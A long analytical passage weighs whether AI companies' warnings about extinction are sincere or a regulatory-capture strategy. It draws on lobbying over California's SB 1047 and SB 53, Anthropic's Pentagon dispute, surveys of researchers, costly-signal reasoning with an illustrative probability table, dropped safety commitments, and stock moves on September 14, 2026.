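Andreessen's firm, a16z, made the most detailed case that the bill would hurt start-ups. a16z (2024) told Wiener that several young companies it had funded had raised well over $100 million to train models, and that the number of models above the threshold was growing quickly. It also said that anyone who modified a covered model might be liable, however little they spent, and that start-ups lacked the "armies of lawyers" big technology companies had to deal with this. The complaint about modified models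 was fair, and later that month legislators exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million adapting a model.

But the same letter reported objections from "nearly every major developer and investor in the AI ecosystem". These objections suggest that most large developers valued any advantage over small rivals less than the freedom they would lose. They don't prove that the bill treated everyone equally, since a rule can burden large firms and still burden small ones more.

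Anthropic is the hardest case to interpret because it helped to weaken California's SB 1047 and then mildly supported it. Among other changes, it asked legislators to remove a new state agency and penalties that could apply before any harm had occurred. Legislators made many of the changes, and in August 2024 Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, partly because it ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous. The bill had exempted those models to protect small companies.

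A narrower bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety plan. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI had urged him to treat companies as complying with state rules if they already followed federal or European ones. Large developers, including Anthropic, already published safety plans voluntarily, so the law changed little for Anthropic and obliged its competitors to continue the practice.

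| Proposal | Who would carry the main burden | Who would be exempt | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's licenses, 2023 | Developers above a capability threshold | Most start-ups and open-source projects | OpenAI proposed it; IBM preferred rules on uses |
| OpenAI's preferred version of the EU AI Act, 2022 | Companies that put AI to high-risk uses | Makers of general-purpose models, from the strictest duties | Microsoft and Google made similar arguments |
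| SB 1047, 2024 | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Developers of cheaper models | OpenAI, Google, Meta and a16z opposed; xAI supported; Anthropic mildly supported after changes |
| SB 53, 2025 | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Smaller frontier developers, from some duties; everyone else, from all | Anthropic supported; OpenAI sought a way to comply through other rules |

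Of the proposals discussed here, only the version of the AI Act that OpenAI lobbied for would have spared the largest developers at the expense of smaller companies. OpenAI argued for it by playing down the danger.

### Sacks and the election money

On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to an essay in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that he was deeply afraid of the technology. Sacks added that Anthropic was mainly to blame for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups.

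Amodei replied a week later that SB 53 exempted smaller companies, and that Anthropic had no reason to hurt start-ups because so many of them were its customers. The exemption is a strong answer to Sacks on that law. Sacks also overstated Anthropic's influence, since state legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, many on subjects such as deepfakes. His worry about start-ups having to follow dozens of different state laws was better founded. Anthropic had helped keep that possible by opposing a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1 in July. Sacks, a venture capitalist, belonged to the part of the industry that had the most to gain from light regulation.

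Most of the large AI companies' political money went toward opposing strict rules, which suggests that these companies don't generally want such rules to protect them from competition. In August 2025, a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state regulation. It reported raising $125 million by the end of the year. Meta set up its own committees to support state candidates friendly to the industry. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favor AI safeguards.

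Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's. Still, he was a leader of a company whose chief executive had warned of extinction, and he was paying to defeat politicians who wanted to act on such warnings. Anthropic's spending is consistent with both sincerity and capture, since a company would pay for rules it believed in or for rules that hurt its rivals.

### What Anthropic lost in Washington

Anthropic's relations with the Trump administration went badly, although the capture theory assumes that a company gains influence by warning of danger. The Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, but the two sides then fell out over the company's terms of use, which prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's models for any lawful purpose, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until February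 27, 2026, to agree.

Amodei refused. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a *supply-chain risk*, which bars military contractors from using its products in their Pentagon work. The government had previously reserved such treatment for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for publicly criticizing it. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation under a different law.

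Anthropic's warnings about AI only partly explain this setback. The immediate cause was a contract dispute, and neither of Anthropic's conditions concerned extinction. Amodei defended the condition on autonomous weapons partly on safety grounds, arguing that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets alone. He objected to surveillance on civil liberties grounds. Pentagon officials replied that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces use a lawful product. They could have made the same argument against a company that had never issued a warning.

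The Trump administration was also hostile to Anthropic for political reasons. Amodei had supported Kamala Harris in 2024, Anthropic had hired former Biden officials, and Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei attributed the administration's dislike partly to his not having donated to Trump or praised him, and to Anthropic's support for AI regulation. He later apologized for the memo's tone.

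OpenAI's Altman had signed the same extinction statement as Amodei, yet on the night the talks with Anthropic collapsed, he announced his own agreement with the Pentagon. He said it included similar limits on surveillance and weapons. So talk of extinction was not enough to make a company an enemy of the administration, and the limits may not have been enough either. Anthropic's positions on regulation probably made the quarrel worse, but it is impossible to say by how much. The episode weakens Sacks's charge, because a company good at turning fear into government favor should have done better, though Anthropic may have tried and failed.

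### Karpf's objection

Karpf believes that Amodei means what he says, but still makes a version of the charge. He thinks the proposals in Amodei's plan for pacing AI "all benefit Anthropic", and that the company could revise them once they became inconvenient. In his view, Amodei wants the government to require everyone to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. This matches one of Yandle's clues, a firm that lobbies for a standard it already meets.

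Karpf mainly objects to the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, but the law requires banks to accept supervisors, who are backed by the threat of heavy fines. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth as much as the employees they sit beside, he expects them to apply for jobs at the company eventually, and if they earn the same, the money will have to come from people invested in the company. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraud Andersen failed to stop as its auditor.

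Amodei's later draft law partly addresses this, because it would require evaluators and could stop Anthropic's own training. But how strict it was in practice would depend on details that the companies know more about than anyone in Congress. Karpf's objection would still apply if the law let the companies choose and pay their own evaluators.

### Distraction from present harms

The charge that danger warnings distract from current harm does not depend on a cartel or a particular law. Kayser-Bril (2026), writing for AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that studies automated decision-making, makes this charge in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. Tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by asking for more research, but he argues that AI companies found a new method, shifting attention from current harm to potential threats. In early 2023, politicians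 were discussing documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes, and the AI Act threatened profits. In his account, talk of extinction made those problems look small and made the companies look like the only people able to control what they had built.

His main evidence is a change in the risks that officials discussed. American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement in a speech and praised the voluntary rules that American companies had accepted. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

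The statement clearly reached her, but it is less clear that it distracted her. In the same speech, she called the AI Act a model for the world and urged lawmakers to adopt it quickly, which they did in 2024. The Commission's best-known proposal to weaken the Act, by delaying its rules for high-risk systems, came in November 2025, more than two years after the speech, and officials defended it mainly as a way to help European businesses compete. Kayser-Bril also finds it suspicious that executives called for a moratorium in March 2023 and then ignored it, but the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had not signed the letter calling for it.

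Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuild the distraction argument step by step. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

1. It increases hype and investment.
2. It lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for self-regulation.
3. It lets companies frame public discussion around future risks.
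4. It leads politicians to focus their bills on future AI.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harm that AI causes today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI, for instance, rose nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry about existential risk. They also point out that executives dominate policy debates in many industries, usually by minimizing risks. As for politicians, Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes in the same season that he vetoed SB 1047, and President Biden's 2023 order on AI covered bias and fraud as well as more distant dangers.

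They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, though they allow that some distraction is possible. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter, so he has a stake in the answer. Their evidence, Newsom's signing of the deepfake bills, shows that legislators did not forget present harms, but not how many more such bills they would have passed if they had not spent much of the year fighting over SB 1047.

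Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the effect on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms, or emphasized its benefits. They then rated how much various risks worried them.

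The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. People in every group worried more about the immediate harms than about catastrophe. If worrying more about one meant worrying less about the other, experiments this large should have detected it.

These experiments cannot show what happens to legislators' attention. Survey respondents can be very worried about two things at once, but a committee has limited time, and if it spends a morning on extinction it has to put off its hearing on hiring software. Legislators also hear from lobbyists, have few staff who understand AI, and need votes from colleagues with other priorities. The participants read a few headlines once, whereas officials have heard these warnings for years, often from the builders in person. A better test would count hearings,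 bills and enforcement actions on present harms, and compare legislatures where talk of extinction was common with similar ones where it was not.

The lobbying over SB 1047 is a small piece of evidence against the distraction theory as it applies to legislators, which holds that an AI company should use distant dangers to draw lawmakers away from present ones. When California was close to passing a law on catastrophic risk, Kwon suggested in a letter to Wiener that states work instead on "issues like potential bias in hiring, deepfakes", and said that OpenAI was ready to help. OpenAI directed lawmakers toward present dangers because this time the bill that threatened it was about distant ones.

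## Whether warnings follow the warners' financial interests

When a bill on catastrophic risk threatened OpenAI, Kwon used his letter to direct legislators to other dangers. If the industry's warnings of extinction are self-interested in the same way, they should come mostly from people who profit from them, and they should become less common once they cost the warners money. These predictions can be checked against surveys of researchers and the shares that some warners gave up.

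### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether it is true or false. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed mathematically that cheap talk can still convey information when the speaker and listener want similar things. The further apart their interests are, the vaguer the information becomes, and beyond some point the listener should ignore the speaker.

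A *costly signal* is an act that is worth doing only, or mainly, for someone who believes what it conveys. Michael Spence gave the classic example in 1973. An employer can't see how able an applicant is, but a degree takes less effort for an able person than for others. If the difference is large enough, only able people get one, and the employer can infer ability from the degree even if the course taught nothing useful. A full-page newspaper advertisement is expensive, but it isn't a costly signal in this sense, because a company that doubts its own message can buy one as easily as a company that believes it.

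Psychologists have found that ordinary listeners reason in a similar way. In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had students read an interview with either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal, who argued for giving prosecutors either more power or less. The criminal persuaded few students when he argued for less, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for more, because self-interest could not explain his position.

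Listeners have a reason to believe Amodei if talk of extinction hurts AI companies, because he then resembles the criminal who wants stronger prosecutors rather than the one who wants weaker ones. He and his critics disagree about whether such talk helps or hurts the companies, and nobody has measured the net effect. The rule about speaking against one's interest therefore can't settle whether company leaders are sincere, because anyone who applies it must first assume which side of that disagreement is right.

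### A test that compares people

One way around this is to compare people with different amounts to gain. If the warnings are advertising or lobbying, alarm should rise with financial stake. Company leaders should be the most alarmed, followed by staff with shares, then former staff, and finally academics and independent pioneers. Leaders should also sound more frightened in public than in private.

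The test is better at refuting the theory than at confirming it. If alarm doesn't rise with financial stake, money is a poor explanation for it. But a rise wouldn't show that money was the cause, because worried people may have chosen to work at these companies, and staff see models that outsiders don't. Academics could also have picked up their fear from the companies, although Bostrom and others had published the argument before most of those companies existed.

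Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces posts in which Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear when he hears them talk. The advertising theory predicts the opposite, that they would sound more alarmed in public than in private. This is one man's account of conversations nobody else can check, and he was accusing these people of recklessness at the time, but he had little reason to make them look more honest than they are.

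### What researchers think

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. The latest survey, from 2024, had 1,580 respondents who had published in leading conferences and journals. The project summed up their answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought" in the full title of its report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Alexander reports that more than half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something comparable, and that 72 percent wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. He describes the respondents as mostly academics.

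For its 2023 survey, the project wrote to about 20,000 authors, described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and paid respondents about $50. Of those invited, 2,778 (15 percent) took part. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report that the project gave each respondent one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The first was about the probability that AI advances would cause this, the second about the probability that they would do so within 100 years, and the third about humans being unable to control AI. The median answer was 5 percent for the first two and 10 percent for the third.

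Those medians can't all be accurate. Extinction from losing control of AI can't be likelier than extinction from AI in general, because it is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Different people answered each version, and the result suggests they were giving rough impressions. AI Impacts' *FAQ* acknowledges this problem and says nobody knows how much of the 5 percent refers to literal extinction. It also mentions another study in which people gave estimates almost a million times lower when asked for odds in a different format. AI Impacts thinks that result is probably an outlier.

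The most useful finding for comparing respondents by financial stake is that those from industry and academia both gave medians of at least 5 percent. Academics clearly took the danger seriously too, although the medians don't show that the two groups were equally worried. Seniority made little difference in 2023, whereas Marks says senior people at AI developers are more concerned.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey's questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If many sceptics did the same, the results would exaggerate concern. AI Impacts answers that 95 percent of people who started the survey finished it, and that respondents who had given the subject little or no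 thought had the same 5 percent median as everyone else. This makes it unlikely that people already worried about AI produced the result, but the views of the 85 percent who never responded are unknown.

A larger survey found much less concern. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a mid-2024 survey that asked researchers to name the one thing about AI that worried them most. Only 3 percent named existential risk, and another 4 percent alignment and control. Malicious use came first, at about 11 percent. Of the 4,260 respondents, 77 percent worked at universities or research organisations, and 87 percent thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

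The two teams disagree about whose method is better. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for the probability of a catastrophe treats researchers as prophets and hides how uncertain they are. AI Impacts replies that the rival survey had a response rate of only 4 percent. O'Donovan and colleagues give 7.6 percent, but that counts everyone who opened the survey. They analysed responses from about 4 percent of the people they invited.

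Their results are easier to reconcile than their methods, because a researcher can think AI has a 5 percent chance of ending humanity and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening. In the AI Impacts survey too, false information such as deepfakes was the scenario that the largest share of respondents, 86 percent, considered a serious concern. More than half of those asked also said people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. So academics take extinction seriously as a possibility, but most don't put it first, unlike Coxon and Hubinger.

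Interviews show a clearer difference between companies and universities. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven who worked at leading AI companies, four who used to, and nine academics. Twenty counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical that it would lead to explosive growth. The advertising theory would predict this difference, but it could also arise if company researchers had seen more automation at work, or had joined because they expected it. Ten participants came through professional contacts and recommendations, including a training programme for safety researchers, so the sample leans toward people who already took the subject seriously.

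Knowledge of safety research could also explain differences in concern that seem to follow financial interests. Severin Field's survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that many skilled researchers had little exposure to basic AI safety ideas, and that those who knew least about them were the least concerned. AI Impacts found a weaker pattern. Respondents who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave estimates that were similar to or somewhat higher than those of respondents who had not.

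Opinion among researchers may have shifted since 2023. That year, Grace and colleagues asked researchers what speed of progress would make them most optimistic, and 35 percent chose slower while 39 percent chose faster. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a new survey in which more than half favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. The surveys asked different questions, so the size of the change is uncertain.

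### Staff, leavers and pioneers

Some of the highest estimates come from people who have left AI companies. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining Britain's AI Security Institute. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent. Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 and founded an alignment non-profit, once gave the same odds of "doom" soon after AI reaches human level. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

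Current staff have given lower estimates. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Hubinger's estimate was similar.

| Group | Stake in AI companies | Published estimates |
|---|---|---|
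| Company leaders | Largest | Amodei: 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" |
| Current staff | Salary and usually shares | Hubinger: over 10% for extinction within a decade; Nanda: 10% or more |
| Former staff | No salary; some keep shares | Irving: about 50%; Kokotajlo: about 80%, according to Alexander |
| Pioneers without a company post | Little or none | Hinton: 10–20% for extinction within 30 years |
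| Published researchers, mostly academics | Mostly little | Median of 5–10% for extinction or something similarly severe |

Alarm does not rise steadily with money in these figures. But the individuals in the table are a poor sample, because people who leave a company out of fear of AI naturally give high estimates, while most employees who leave say nothing. The former staff show that someone can be extremely alarmed without a salary from an AI company, but not that former staff as a group are more alarmed than current staff.

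Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study that asked several groups for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Specialists in existential risk, of whom there were only 15, gave the highest median estimate, 4.75 percent. AI experts gave 3 percent, experts on nuclear and biological dangers 2 percent, and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, 0.38 percent. Because the specialists in existential risk study such dangers for a living, they gain from interest in catastrophe without owning shares in AI. The study can't show whether that incentive or their knowledge explains their higher estimates.

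Alexander uses such evidence to argue that AI experts outside the companies are "just as concerned" as those inside. The surveys support his strongest point, that fear is common among people with nothing to sell. But his claim of equal concern goes too far, because the survey medians only set a minimum for each group and the interviews found a difference between the groups.

Alexander also writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio "was affiliated with a major AI company". This is wrong about Hinton, who worked at Google from 2013 to 2023, and Google owned DeepMind for most of that time. Alexander himself mentions the job a few sentences earlier. His claim would be correct if it covered only the period after Hinton began campaigning. The mistake matters because Hinton became most outspoken when he left Google, which makes him better evidence about how alarm changes when a financial tie ends than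 about people who never had one.

Staff with large financial stakes have also raised concerns. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the petition from July, lists 1,171 employees, including OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan. But their request for tools to slow AI down cost their employers nothing at the time.

Hubinger's reply to Coxon was less convenient for his employer, Anthropic. According to Stanciuc, Hubinger wrote that the company was doing its best but was "not clearly on track" to have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Saying that AI is dangerous may make a company's product look powerful, but it's harder to see what the company gains when its own head of alignment says it doesn't know how to make the product safe.

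### The heads of the largest companies

In December 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely compared what the heads of large technology companies had said about extinction from AI. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were then in technology, and all nine had benefited from excitement about AI. If fear were good for business, their leaders should have been spreading it. Lovely found that Musk was the only current leader of such a company who had explicitly said that AI threatened humanity's existence.

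Most of the others played down the danger or avoided the subject. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving, even if it came quickly. When asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook answered "more hysterical". Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped", and Huang compared AI to a microwave oven. When an interviewer asked Tim Cook of Apple about extinction, he called for regulation but did not answer the question. Google's Sundar Pichai was a partial exception, since he named losing control of the technology as a possible downside.

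Lovely also retells a story from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, in which Zuckerberg invited Musk to dinner in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings about AI. Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world by moving into AI. At least one head of a large technology company therefore saw such warnings as bad for business, years before anyone accused AI companies of using them as advertising.

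"Stake" can mean two things, which weakens the comparison. Microsoft and Apple have more money in total than Anthropic, but they would survive if AI disappointed everyone, and Anthropic would not. The specialised companies have the most at stake if we measure the share of a company's future that depends on AI. Three of their leaders, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, signed the extinction statement, though Hassabis fits this group less neatly because his laboratory belongs to Google. A young company also needs attention more than Apple does. So the advertising theory could still be right despite Lovely's comparison if warnings help specialised companies but not giants.

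But that version of the theory doesn't easily explain the specialists who reject the alarm. Nearly all of Nvidia's growth comes from AI, yet Huang dismisses the danger. Mensch needs money for Mistral as badly as Amodei once did for Anthropic, and LeCun has a new company to promote. Their businesses depend on AI as much as Anthropic's does, but none of them promotes AI by warning about it.

Lovely also found that the leaders who had warned became more optimistic as their companies grew. Altman had published his fears in 2015, but in November 2023 he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." In an essay he published in September 2024, he did not mention extinction, and the only drawback he specified was upheaval in the job market. The next month, Amodei published a 14,000-word essay on how well things could go, partly to counter his reputation as a pessimist.

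Lovely thinks the leaders' fears were real and that investors, lawyers and the prospect of regulation gave them reasons to speak more carefully. A cynic could instead argue that a laboratory with no product may need a frightening story to raise money and can drop it once it has customers. Under either explanation, the leaders would grow quieter as their companies became more valuable, so their softening isn't evidence for one over the other.

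In September 2026 the pattern reversed. Amodei called for a slowdown when Anthropic was more valuable than ever and about to sell shares to the public, and Altman agreed with him. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* noted that several chief executives had "suddenly begun calling for a slowdown" after Coxon resigned. They may have been responding to Coxon's audience of millions, since a leader who dismissed the danger that week would have looked reckless. But Pachocki and Amodei had both voiced concern before Coxon resigned, and the attack on Hugging Face had given the leaders a new reason to be afraid.

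The reversal was narrower than it looked, because Huang and Nadella did not join the call to slow down. Lovely's first finding therefore largely held. The biggest change was in what the heads of the specialised companies were willing to say.

### What the warners gave up

Daniel Kokotajlo's sacrifice is the best documented. When he left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked departing staff to promise never to criticize it and told them they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. He refused. The New York Times valued his shares at about $1.7 million, and he said they made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. Alexander's figure of $2 million is a little high but roughly right.

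Kokotajlo does not seem to have lost the money in the end. After Vox reported on the terms in May 2024, OpenAI said that it had never taken back anyone's earned shares and would not do so, and it released most former employees from the promise not to criticize it. His refusal is still a meaningful signal because he expected at the time to lose most of what he owned. All he gained by refusing was the freedom to criticize the company, which would matter little to someone with no serious criticism to make.

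Coxon's loss is harder to estimate. Alexander writes that he was "likely giving up millions of dollars in equity", which is a plausible estimate for a researcher at a company whose shares began trading about ten weeks later. None of his Anthropic shares had vested, so he would have had to keep working there to receive them. He therefore gave up future pay, while Kokotajlo risked money he had already earned. Any employee who quits that early loses their unvested shares, including one who is simply exhausted. Coxon's decision to leave the whole industry is more telling, because someone who was merely tired of Anthropic could have moved to a competitor, as Leike did when he left OpenAI for Anthropic.

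Hinton probably gave up the least money relative to his means. He had told an interviewer that he was getting too old for detailed technical work, and Google had paid $44 million in 2013 for the company he founded with two students, so he was unlikely to need the salary. His main sacrifice was to say publicly that he partly regretted the work that had made him famous. He was already one of the best-known scientists in his field, so he didn't need to raise an alarm to get press attention.

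### What a sacrifice is worth as evidence

The probability rule for judging whether a warning indicates a real danger can also be used to judge whether the speaker is sincere. The relevant ratio is the chance that a sincere speaker would act as this one did, divided by the chance that an insincere speaker would.

Suppose a listener starts out thinking that an AI researcher is as likely to be sincere as not. All the numbers below are invented.

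| What the listener observes | Chance if the speaker believes it | Chance if the speaker doesn't | Ratio | Listener's new estimate of sincerity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The researcher issues a warning | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% |
| The researcher gives up a fortune over it | 5% | 0.1% | 50 | 98% |
| The researcher keeps the job and the fortune | 95% | 99.9% | 0.95 | 49% |

The warning raises the listener's estimate that the researcher is sincere only from 50 to 60 percent, because an insincere researcher with something to gain would probably have issued it too. The sacrifice raises her estimate to 98 percent. Few sincere researchers would give up the money, but far fewer insincere ones would, and the estimate depends on the ratio between those two chances. The reasons for leaving matter as much as the sum, because if one insincere researcher in 100 would have given up the money for some other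 reason, such as exhaustion or a grudge, the ratio falls to 5 and her estimate to 83 percent.

The last row bears on the common objection that people who really feared AI would quit. If only 5 percent of sincere researchers would give up a fortune, a researcher's decision to stay is almost no evidence of insincerity. Someone who thinks half of them would quit should lower her estimate that the researcher is sincere to about 33 percent. The disagreement is therefore over how many frightened people would leave behind wealth, colleagues and a chance to make the technology safer. That number seems low, judging by the physicists who kept working on the atomic bomb after Germany surrendered.

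Kokotajlo's refusal therefore makes it very likely that he is frightened, but his reasons determine whether he is right to put the chance of extinction at 80 percent.

### Promises kept and dropped

A company can't resign in protest, but it can promise to do something expensive. Making the promise costs little, so it becomes a costly signal only when the company keeps it under pressure.

In 2023 Anthropic published a policy under which it would pause the training or release of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. This was the clearest attempt by a leading AI company to commit to acting on its own warnings even if it lost money by doing so. In February 2026 Anthropic removed the commitment to pause even if its competitors did not. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be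 less safe.

This argument is coherent, and it resembles the one that led Anthropic's founders to build AI. But Anthropic already knew it had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. It dropped the promise as competition grew fiercer, when keeping it would have cost the company more and revealed more about its motives. In November 2026 Amodei wrote that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Outsiders can't observe what the company's leaders believe, whereas under the old policy they could at least compare Anthropic's conduct with written conditions.

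Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or a large part of its lead, for its mission. Some of these losses are real. Anthropic delayed the general sale of Claude Mythos and risked its Pentagon contract, though the dispute with the Pentagon was not about extinction.

His own account of Anthropic's strategy makes such losses harder to interpret. He calls it a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices attract talented people and competitors then copy them. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that customers and the media sometimes respond in a similar way. The strategy may be good for the world, but if he is right, Anthropic recovers some of what its caution costs, so an outsider can't treat the full cost of a safety measure as a sacrifice.

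Anthropic's September 2026 commitment to embedded evaluators went in the opposite direction from its February decision, because it gave outsiders more power to embarrass the company. Amodei reported that Anthropic had begun working with them by late November. That shows the company has started to keep its promise, but not how independent the evaluators are. The commitment will become expensive if the evaluators report something that could delay a profitable model and Anthropic lets them publish it.

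On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". The center had also organized the extinction statement that Amodei signed in 2023. It now accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers also cited the abandoned commitment to pause. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute.

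The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they can't all have meant the same thing. Some think Anthropic does too little about a danger it describes correctly, and others think it exaggerates the danger. Most of them also gave up little by signing. But the charge is based on Anthropic's conduct, and Amodei partly concedes it when he writes that his strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

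## How investors and the public responded

If danger warnings work as advertising, they should make investors and customers keener on the companies that issue them. Monday, September 14, 2026, was the first day of stock trading after Amodei called for a slowdown and Altman and Musk agreed with him. Investors sold shares in many companies that depend on AI, but bought shares in some of the biggest spenders on it.

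### The markets on September 14

Choe (2026), in *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*, linked losses in AI stocks to the weekend's warnings. Nvidia closed 3.4 percent lower, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, lost 2 percent. In Tokyo, SoftBank, one of the largest investors in OpenAI, fell 10.7 percent. But the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost only about half a percent, and more of its shares rose than fell. In Seoul, the chip maker SK Hynix closed down more than 6 percent and its rival Samsung more than 4 percent, according to Sunil (2026), in *AI stocks fall after CEOs unite behind calls for slowdown*.

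By contrast, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta were up in morning trading, according to Roytburg's *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (2026). Alphabet and Meta probably kept their gains, since their sector, communication services, closed 2.79 percent higher, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026).

| Company or sector | Part in the AI business | Change on September 14 | Measured |
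|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | Invests in OpenAI | −10.7% | At the close |
| SK Hynix | Sells memory chips | More than −6% | At the close |
| Nvidia | Sells AI chips | −3.4% | At the close |
| SpaceX | Owns xAI | −2% | At the close |
| Intel, AMD, Marvell | Sell chips | −5% to −6% | In the morning |
| Amazon | Builds data centers | About −1.6% | In the morning |
| Alphabet | Builds data centers and models | Almost +2% | In the morning |
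| Microsoft | Builds data centers | +1.6% | In the morning |
| Meta | Builds data centers and models | About +1.4% | In the morning |
| S&P 500 technology sector | Mixed | −1.67% | At the close |
| S&P 500 communication services sector | Includes Alphabet and Meta | +2.79% | At the close |

Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, explained the split to Roytburg in terms of who pays for data centers. As long as AI improves exponentially, he said, Microsoft, Amazon and Google have to keep building them. If progress slows, they can stop building and keep earning money from the ones they have. He compared this to the period after the pandemic, when Amazon cut back on building warehouses and its cash flow surged.

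The same slowdown in data center construction could enrich Microsoft and hurt Nvidia. In a hypothetical case, a company has $100 billion a year left after running costs, spends $80 billion of it on new data centers, and keeps $20 billion. If it cuts the construction budget to $30 billion and its other income holds steady, it keeps $70 billion, but its suppliers lose more than 60 percent of its orders.

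Luria himself doubted that a slowdown was coming, because no company had announced a halt to training. Another analyst, Dan Ives, thought spending might not fall even if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, since Meta and other developers would use the time to catch up.

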